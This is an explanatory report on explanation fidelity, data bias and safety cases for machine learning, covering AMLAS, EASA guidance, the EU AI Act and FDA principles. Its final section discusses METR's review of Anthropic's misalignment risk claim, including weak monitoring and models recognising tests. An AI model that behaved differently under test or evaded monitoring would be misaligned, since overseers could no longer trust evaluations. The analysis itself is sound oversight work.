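For the neural network without gender as an input, the gap shrank with better data, consistent with the argument. It fell from 4.61 points when the training data covered 20% of the range of working hours to 2.94 points at full coverage. For the network with gender as an input, the gap instead grew nearly sixfold, from 0.50 points at 20% coverage to 2.93 at full coverage.

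Leaving out an input also had the opposite effect from the one in the simulation. The neural network's mean gap was 6.7 points without gender and 7.8 with it, and 7.0 points without nationality and 8.3 with it. (The smaller figures in the paper's text for the gender comparison are maximum gaps from average, according to its table.) Mhasawade and colleagues attribute the contrast to a more complicated relation between the features and income in the real data.

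The simulations are good evidence that some data faults can widen a fidelity gap. The census results show that engineers cannot judge the quality of their data by the size of the gap, or even by whether it widens or narrows. Both sets of experiments used only LIME, so other methods might behave differently.

### Gaps despite balanced data

The strongest evidence that a failed explanation may have causes other than data bias comes from an experiment designed to remove that bias. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) used 1,610 pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words such as "he" and "she". They trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to identify the gender in these sentences. The models started from random parameters and saw no other data, so they could not have picked up a bias from earlier training.

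The team then applied six attribution methods and scored the explanations on seven measures, including faithfulness and stability. In more than 80% of runs, the scores differed significantly between male and female sentences. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanation methods themselves contribute to such gaps.

The experiment is less conclusive about how much the methods contribute. In the team's wider tests, different methods often favoured the same gender for a given model, which suggests that the model determines the direction of the gap. A statistically significant difference can also be small. Of 5,040 runs across all the datasets and models, 72% showed a significant difference, but only 55% showed a significant difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, if explanations differ this often when the data are balanced, a difference alone is weak evidence of unbalanced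 data.

An explanation can also fail when a language model turns attribution scores into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write explanations of unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Some groups received less faithful explanations because the language models made plausible but false statements about feature values that were more common in those groups. Switching to a more faithful language model removed this disparity, although the model that made the decisions and its training data stayed the same.

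### Good fidelity does not clear the data

Bias can also make a model easier to explain. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow had a serious data fault, but a patch of background was enough to explain its predictions. In the simulation with strong concept shift, the linear model without the group as an input could not represent the opposite effects of L. Its fidelity gap was still only 0.04 points, because LIME's linear surrogates could match the model almost perfectly.

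*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an extreme case involving a model built to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays. In one subgroup of patients, the model flagged 98.4% of those with the condition and 98.3% of those without it. A surrogate that always answered "enlarged heart" would agree with the model on about 98% of these patients. The surrogate would have an excellent fidelity score even though the model is useless for this subgroup, because it flags patients at nearly the same rate whether or not they have the condition.

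Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar case when they trained models to predict bar exam results using only features that carried no information about race. The models gave every student the same prediction, and the fidelity gap disappeared.

Engineers who look for data bias only where explanations fail will therefore tend to miss faults that give a model a simple rule.

### How much a failure should change an engineer's mind

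Bayes' theorem combines these considerations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the regions engineers examine have biased data. Explanations fail in 60% of the biased regions and in 30% of the others. The probability of bias after a failure is

P(bias | failure) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

In a thousand regions, the explanation would fail in 60 with biased data and 270 with sound data. A failure therefore raises the probability of bias from 10% to about 18%, but the data are still much more likely to be sound. If the explanation succeeds, the probability of bias falls only to 6%.

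A follow-up test can add to the evidence. Suppose the engineers find a high error rate in the region, and that this result is four times as likely if the data are biased as if they are not. The odds of bias after the failure were 60 to 270. Multiplying by four gives odds of 240 to 270, or a probability of 47%. To reach 90%, the engineers would need follow-up results about 40 times as likely with biased data as with unbiased data.

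The factor of four has to hold among regions where the explanation has already failed, so a second explanation method can add less than it seems to. Correlated features that make LIME fail may make SHAP fail too. If SHAP fails every time LIME does, running SHAP as well leaves the probability at 18%.

The result also depends on the kind of bias. If a spurious correlation makes the model so simple that explanations fail in only 20% of biased regions, a failed explanation lowers the probability of bias from 10% to about 7%.

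Nobody has measured these failure rates for a pedestrian detector. The manufacturer could estimate them by planting faults in copies of its training data, training a detector on each copy, and counting how often the explanations fail. The estimates would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but they would show whether explanations fail more often when the data are biased.

### Explanations that change over time

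A single failure is hard to interpret because engineers rarely know how well the explanation method should have worked. Comparing explanations over time avoids part of this problem. If the model, the method and its settings stay fixed, a lasting change in the explanations that exceeds random variation must come from the inputs.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines explanation shift as a difference between the explanations of a model's predictions on its original data and on new data. Engineers detect it by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart. If the classifier does better than guessing on explanations it has not seen, the new inputs affect the model differently. The manufacturer could use this method to compare its training images with road footage without labelling the footage. *DriftGuard*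 (2026) applies a similar idea to supply chain forecasts, using changes in SHAP scores to find what made a forecast worse.

In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether explanations could warn of a model's failure in advance. They used simulated graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, and a classifier that could recognise a positive graph from either of two patterns. They gradually removed one pattern and then the other. While the second pattern remained, the classifier could still give the right answer, but its explanations shifted towards that pattern.

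They defined failure using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Their main signal measured how much less importance the explanations gave to the links that originally mattered. It gave no warning for one of the four kinds of gradual change, so they added a second signal that tracked how importance moved between parts of the graph. In simulations of 130 steps, the typical warning with both signals came 8 to 14.5 steps before the 90% guarantee failed.

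The warning depended on the model having a second pattern to fall back on. Only 18 of the 30 trained models passed the researchers' test for this. Among the other 12, the main signal typically came 3.5 steps too late.

The most important result for data bias is that the main signal missed a covariate shift in all 30 runs. The researchers had made the background of the graphs denser, which broke the guarantee in every run. The second signal did detect the change. In a separate test on real transaction records, neither the explanation signals nor the other label-free signals warned of an abrupt market shutdown.

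Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found the same problem in tabular data. They added noise to the inputs of models built from decision trees, including one that predicts reoffending. The models became much less reliable, and false positives rose sharply for some protected groups, but the SHAP explanations stayed stable. The researchers mainly compared the top-ranked features and their order, so they could have missed changes in the size of the scores. They avoided LIME for this comparison because its random variation could look like drift.

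A change in explanations is therefore better evidence that the inputs have changed than one failed explanation is that the data are biased. But steady explanations do not show that the inputs are unchanged. A monitor would also fail to detect the manufacturer's shortage of night scenes if it compared new footage with the car's first month of driving instead of with the training images.

### A diagnostic procedure

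The best use of a failed explanation is as a reason to investigate. Engineers can start by collecting the images with the lowest fidelity and looking for what they have in common, which may be a condition that nobody thought to label, such as unlit roads. Suppose that, for the invented detector, most of them are night scenes. The engineers can then proceed in five steps:

1. **Vary the method's settings.** They rerun LIME with different random seeds, more altered copies and a larger number of patches. If allowing more patches raises fidelity at night from 80% to 94%, the original explanations were simply too short.
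2. **Check the error in the region.** They label a few hundred night images and count missed pedestrians and false alarms separately. In the X-ray study, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups, but the share of patients with the condition also ranged from 8% to 61%, so accuracy alone was hard to compare.
3. **Check the density of the data.** They compare the 100 night images in the training set with the 1,000 that traffic records would call for, and look at how many show unlit roads.
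4. **Collect data.** They film and label 900 new night images. As a control, they also prepare 900 new day images.
5. **Retrain and measure again.** They train several detectors with the new night images and several with the new day images, then compare error and fidelity on the same held-out night scenes, with the same LIME settings.

The control matters because any retraining can change both the model and its explanations. If the new night images help no more than the new day images, the shortage of night scenes was probably not the cause. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result relative to the control.

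| Night error | Night fidelity | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The shortage of night scenes contributed to both problems |
| Falls | Stays the same or drops | The data were inadequate, but the explanations failed for another reason |
| Stays the same | Rises | The model became easier to imitate without becoming more accurate |
| Stays the same | Stays the same or drops | The cause may be a missing input, faulty labels or a difficult task |

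A detector could well improve while its explanations get worse, since the census model with gender as an input had a larger gap when its training data had full coverage. If neither error nor fidelity improves, the engineers can test for a missing input by adding one, such as a light sensor reading, and retraining. In the concept-shift simulation, adding the missing input removed more than three-quarters of the gap without any new cases.

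## How safety cases and certification rules join the four

An argument must connect test results, data checks and explanations to a claim about safety before they can help someone decide whether to deploy a system. A group at the University of York has developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building that argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a component that detects stop signs.

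### The six stages of AMLAS

At each stage, engineers fill in a template for one part of the safety case. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that splits a claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence.

| Stage | Claim it supports | What it takes from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment | The hazard analysis of the whole system, and descriptions of the system and its environment |
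| 2. Requirements | The machine learning requirements correctly express that share | The safety requirements from stage 1 |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | The machine learning requirements from stage 2 |
| 4. Learning | The development process was sound, and the chosen model passes the developers' own tests | The requirements from stage 2, and the development and internal test data from stage 3 |
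| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on cases its developers did not use | The requirements from stage 2, separate data from stage 3 and the model from stage 4 |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the finished system | The verified model, and the descriptions from stage 1 |

In Stage 1, engineers set requirements without considering machine learning. They ask how many stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, for example by comparing it with a careful human driver, and how many video frames will show each sign. In the worked example, this leads to three requirements. The component must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the car's path. The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. At 30 frames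 a second, a false alarm rate just under 1% would still produce a phantom sign about every three seconds, so the second requirement is safe only if the car waits to detect a sign in several frames before reacting.

In stage 2, engineers translate these requirements into terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how accurately it places them. The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

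The translation can lose part of the meaning. A detector that never raises a false alarm but finds only 90% of signs can score 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask engineers to show that a model with an acceptable score also meets the three original requirements. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the box that a model draws around a pedestrian at a crossing must be no more than 10% larger than the person. A model that drew no boxes would comply, so this requirement needs others alongside it.

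Stage 3 turns the requirements into demands on the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness means at least one example of every workable combination of the listed conditions. Three or four levels for each of the six conditions give up to 1,728 combinations. In the example, the engineers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The images come from Germany although the car will drive in Britain, so the engineers remove signs that Britain does not use. Paterson and colleagues do not mention that Germans drive on the right, so most of the signs in the remaining images stand on the other side of the road.

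During stage 4, developers log their choices and the reasons for them. Several models usually pass the internal tests, and the developers have to decide which balance of missed signs and false alarms is safest for the car.

Stage 5 uses data that the developers have never seen. These data should include more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The system will probably score worse on them than on the road, so engineers cannot read the score as a failure rate in use unless they reweight the cases. If they also use formal proof, they must justify the claim that the proved property expresses the requirement's intent. In an illustrative plot, the stop sign detector meets its target until the simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5, so the engineers have to argue that real fog on the car's routes stays below that level.

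Stage 6 covers deployment in the car. The car's small computer may need a lighter software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on the real hardware. They also plan online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements while it runs, and the car switches to a backup if the component fails to meet them. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still right. When one team applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

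Other teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system and for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. These projects are evidence that people can apply the method, but nobody has compared accident rates with and without it. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four demands on data from a safety perspective.

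AMLAS has stages for requirements, data and verification, but none for explanation.

### Explanations in a case for weaning patients off ventilators

Some of the same researchers have tried to find where explanations fit in a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety case for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may urgently have to put it back, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction be timely.

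The team trained a convolutional neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, using 25 features of each patient. The network's AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the models that people can interpret directly. The team judged the difference worth the loss of interpretability, and used three explanation methods to support separate claims:

| Method | What it found | Claim it supported |
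|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Some patients whose extubation failed made a prediction worse | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement |
| DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method | The most important features match clinical practice | The model relies on valid clinical factors |
| Counterfactual examples | At least five features had to change to reverse one prediction | The model is robust for that patient |

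The researchers used the first method to help decide whether to train on patients with failed extubations, who had needed their tube back within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too early. They trained one model with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two models disagreed. The model trained without them was right. Three of the 15 training examples that most harmed the other model's prediction came from these patients, and the researchers decided to leave the group out.

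This is weak evidence for a decision about a whole group. It rests mainly on one test patient, and three out of 15 is hard to interpret unless we know what share of the training data these patients made up. Patients of this kind will also appear when the model is in use, so relabelling them as not yet ready might have taught the model more than removing them.

DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on a real input with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference among the features. Averaged over the dataset, the most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and a published weaning checklist supported this ranking. However, a feature with a low average score can matter greatly for a few patients. The scores also depend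 on the reference input, which the team set to the minimum value of every feature.

A counterfactual example is a slightly altered input that produces a different output. Jia and colleagues generated three for a 78-year-old woman whom the model would have kept on the ventilator. The two smallest each changed five features, including the ventilator's mode and the result of a breathing trial. They take five as the minimum needed to reverse the prediction, but a search that returns three examples does not rule out a change to four features that would also reverse it. A verifier could prove whether such a change exists. Jia and colleagues do acknowledge that one patient is not enough to establish robustness, and they mark that part of the safety case as unfinished.

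They also leave two claims undeveloped, one about the quality of the data and one about the correctness of the software. They conclude that explanations make a valuable contribution to a safety case but "are not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". An explanation describes what a model does, and someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge whether the model should do it. They add that a model like theirs will often need clinical trials before deployment.

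### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

A safety case that relies on explanations needs an argument that they are good enough for the purpose. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for one. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and it breaks this down into three parts:

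- **Right method:** the method explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

What engineers have to provide depends on the context. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, whereas the makers of a self-driving car may need one only after an incident. Ward and Habli also warn that a high-fidelity explanation can mislead its users, for instance because several quite different explanations may fit the model equally well.

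Ward and Habli apply the template to a system by DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and check the map against the scan. Ward and Habli consider the map a faithful explanation by definition, because it is the second network's actual input. The argument covers only the link between the networks, so if the second network produces a wrong diagnosis or referral from a correct map, nothing in the system shows why.

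In the template, explanations also inform earlier stages of development. Ward and Habli expect engineers to use them to find weaknesses in the data while still collecting it, so the data depends partly on explanations of earlier models.

### What each part needs from the others

Each row of this table shows what one part of the case needs from the other three.

| | From specification | From data | From verification | From explanation |
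|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | | Examples of what words cannot define, and how often each condition occurs | Failures that expose a missing or mistaken requirement | Learned behaviour that nobody asked for, so that someone can permit or forbid it |
| **Data** | The operational design domain, target proportions and rules for labelling | | Error rates that show which conditions need more examples | Suspicious features to count in the dataset |
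| **Verification** | Requirements to check, and limits on acceptable error | Labelled cases from the conditions of use | | Possible shortcuts to test |
| **Explanation** | A view of which features should matter | Realistic inputs, and a baseline for comparison | Checks that the explanation matches the model | |

Some of these needs are stronger than others. Verification is impossible without a requirement to check, and test scores mean little without suitable data. Explanations, in the last column, provide only leads to investigate. Engineers can specify, collect data and test without them, though they may then overlook a shortcut that works in both the training data and the tests. A gap in the specification therefore does more damage than a poor explanation, because it carries over into the other three parts.

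### When the evidence is circular

The dependencies run in both directions, so evidence can travel in a circle. Suppose the invented manufacturer's crew filmed almost entirely by day, and the engineers used the recordings four times:

1. They counted the scenes and wrote into the specification that 1% of driving happens at night.
2. They trained the detector on most of the recordings.
3. They tested it on the rest and measured an error rate of about 0.7%.
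4. They explained its decisions on the same images. With fidelity of 95% by day and 80% at night, the average was 94.85%.

The data match the specification, the detector passes its test, and the explanations look faithful. But these results are all misleading about night driving for the same reason.

Bayes' theorem shows how much such agreement is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of datasets are biased, and that each of four checks passes for 90% of sound datasets and 30% of biased ones. If the checks were independent, four passes would be

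0.9⁴ / 0.3⁴ = 81

times as likely with sound data as with biased data. The probability of bias would fall from 10% to about 0.14%. If all four checks rely on the same recordings, so that they always pass or fail together, four passes are only three times as likely with sound data, and the probability falls to 3.6%. The manufacturer's position is worse still. A comparison of its training set with its own test set would pass however few night scenes both contained, so passing leaves the probability at 10%.

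The ventilation study is an example of this problem. The same hospital records supplied the training examples, the performance figures and the reference input for DeepLIFT. The labels presumably record when doctors removed the tube. If so, the model learned to imitate those doctors, and the features doctors consider important would rank highest even if the doctors often removed it too late. The match with clinical expectations is good evidence that the model did not learn something absurd, but weak evidence that its predictions are timely.

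Some official research recommends a similar loop. The MLEAP Consortium names two pillars for judging whether data are complete and representative: the operational design domain and the trained model, whose behaviour gives engineers feedback for correcting the dataset. This feedback helps engineers find conditions in which the model performs badly, but only if the test inputs include those conditions. If the test inputs come from the same recordings as the dataset, unlit roads will be missing from both.

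### What restores independence

For each piece of evidence, engineers can ask whether it would have looked different if the original recordings had been biased. Testing on a random split of those recordings would not reveal the bias, because the test data would share it. Test data collected by another crew, on other routes and with other cameras, probably would. Even separately collected data can miss a bias, though, as the Spanish X-rays shared one of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 training data.

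Outside figures, such as traffic records, are cheaper than new images because nobody has to label a photograph.

Expert review helps if the experts draw on knowledge that did not go into the dataset. A road safety specialist might ask about people lying in the road, whom the camera crew had not thought to film. Doctors who reviewed the ventilation model could recognise implausible factors, but they would be poor judges of habits they shared with the doctors in the records. The published weaning checklist was a better test of the model because it came from outside the database.

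A proof is independent of the recordings only if the property it proves and the region of inputs it covers are also independent of them. For aircraft collision avoidance, the laws of motion can supply such a property. A proof of local robustness around the manufacturer's own daytime images would have the same bias as those images.

Monitoring in use samples the cases the detector actually encounters, which no earlier test can do. But the detector's own output does not show when it has missed a pedestrian, so the manufacturer needs a second source, such as radar or a driver who brakes when the detector reports an empty road. The evidence also arrives only after people have faced the risk. A cautious manufacturer would start with daytime driving, let the detector run at night without controlling the car, and extend its use once the night results were good enough.

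### The W-shaped process in aviation

European aviation guidance includes a separate check of the data in its development process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of EASA's W-shaped process. In the first half of the W, engineers start with the requirements, prepare the data, plan the training, train a model and evaluate it on the test set. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. The next step, which EASA calls independent data and learning verification, confirms that the data met the requirements and that engineers used them correctly throughout. The last step is to verify the requirements of the whole system.

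EASA attaches numbered objectives to these steps, along with the "means of compliance" it expects to accept as evidence. Stefani and colleagues describe those that concern the completeness and representativeness of the data:

- **DA-04** asks for written quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin.
- **DM-07-2** expects the data to follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and names statistical tests such as chi-square.
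- **DM-07-5** concerns the independence of the samples in the different datasets.
- **DM-08** calls for confirmation that the test data cover the whole operational design domain.
- **LM-16** anticipates coverage of pairs of conditions, which is part of completeness.

None of these sets a numerical threshold for representativeness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) adds that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on which tools and methods to use. An applicant therefore has to propose a measure and defend it. The chi-square test is the most obvious suggestion, but it rejects almost any very large dataset, so an applicant who uses it may fail because of a trivial mismatch.

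EASA's concept paper divides its explainability objectives by audience. Those under AI assurance serve development and the period after operations, while those under human factors cover explanations for people using the system during a flight. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, which is close to Ward and Habli's "right context". It added in its conference paper that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output unchecked in safety-related work. By that principle, a manufacturer that used AI to label its training images would have to check the labels or qualify the labelling tool.

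Most of this is still guidance or proposal. EASA published Issue 02 of the concept paper in March 2024 and cautioned that it is not definitive guidance, although the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August.

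In November 2025, EASA took the first step towards binding rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the consultation would close in February 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA still presented the specifications as proposals in its September conference paper.

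### Articles 10, 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act

EASA's proposal responds to the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles correspond closely to data, explanation and verification.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Delseny and colleagues disagreed about whether training data must be representative too, and the Act requires that it is. The Act does not define "sufficiently". Its definition of test data refers to an independent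 evaluation of the system but does not explain how to make the evaluation independent.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, give information that helps to explain its output. The article does not prescribe an explanation method or set a minimum standard for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the model. A provider could formally comply with heat maps that barely depend on the model, unless an assessor asked for evidence that they were faithful.

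Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. An overall figure of 99.3% for the invented detector would be correct for its test set but seriously misleading about its performance on the road, so the declaration's value depends on compliance with Article 10.

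Under the 2024 text, these articles apply directly to many medical devices. For cars and aircraft, EU lawmakers must instead take them into account when writing the rules for those sectors. Article 108 sets this requirement for aviation, which is why EASA is drafting its own specifications. The articles would affect the pedestrian detector through the rules for approving vehicles.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act is therefore a safer source for a provider's deadline than older summaries.

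### Road vehicles and medical devices

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. It extends two existing standards, ISO 26262 on faults in electronic systems and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. ISO 21448 is more relevant to a detector that misses people at night even though no component has failed.

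ISO/PAS 8800 covers the derivation of safety requirements, the dataset life cycle, verification and validation, monitoring in operation, and an assurance argument that connects them. AMLAS links much the same elements, and Paterson and colleagues list the specification among the industry guidance that their method has supported.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices that contain AI, published ten principles of good machine learning practice with its Canadian and British counterparts. One is that data should represent the intended patients. Another is that training and test sets should be independent, and that developers should consider dependence arising from shared patients, data acquisition methods or sites. This standard is stricter than a random split, and the ventilation model's evaluation would probably not meet it.

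A longer FDA draft from January 2025 recommends what manufacturers should submit about the whole life cycle of an AI-enabled device, including where its data came from, how it performs in relevant subgroups and how it will be monitored. In December 2024, the agency also finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model, such as retraining, and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application each time, which makes it practical to update the model using monitoring results. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to explain why.

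### The weakest parts of a case for a frontier model

These methods and rules assume a component with a limited task. Paterson and colleagues say their work is mainly about traditional models, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. The hazard analysis in stage 1 needs a defined system and environment, but people use general-purpose models for tasks that the developers never listed.

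Developers of the most capable language models nevertheless publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

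METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. This is like accepting a car's detector because the car cannot go fast enough to hurt anyone. Such an argument can be sound, but it stops holding when the car gets faster, and language models are improving quickly.

Verification was weaker: METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A test is poor evidence if it would probably give the same result whether or not the risk was higher. The manufacturer's comparison of its two biased datasets has the same flaw. Verification is also harder when models recognise tests.

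Misaligned behaviour is also harder to specify than a missed stop sign. Nobody has a complete list of what would count as misaligned, so a reviewer cannot say how much of it the tests covered. Explanations cannot yet make up for this, because current proofs about how language models work cover only small models or single layers, and nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its parameters.

Monitoring should provide the independent evidence that tests before deployment cannot. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
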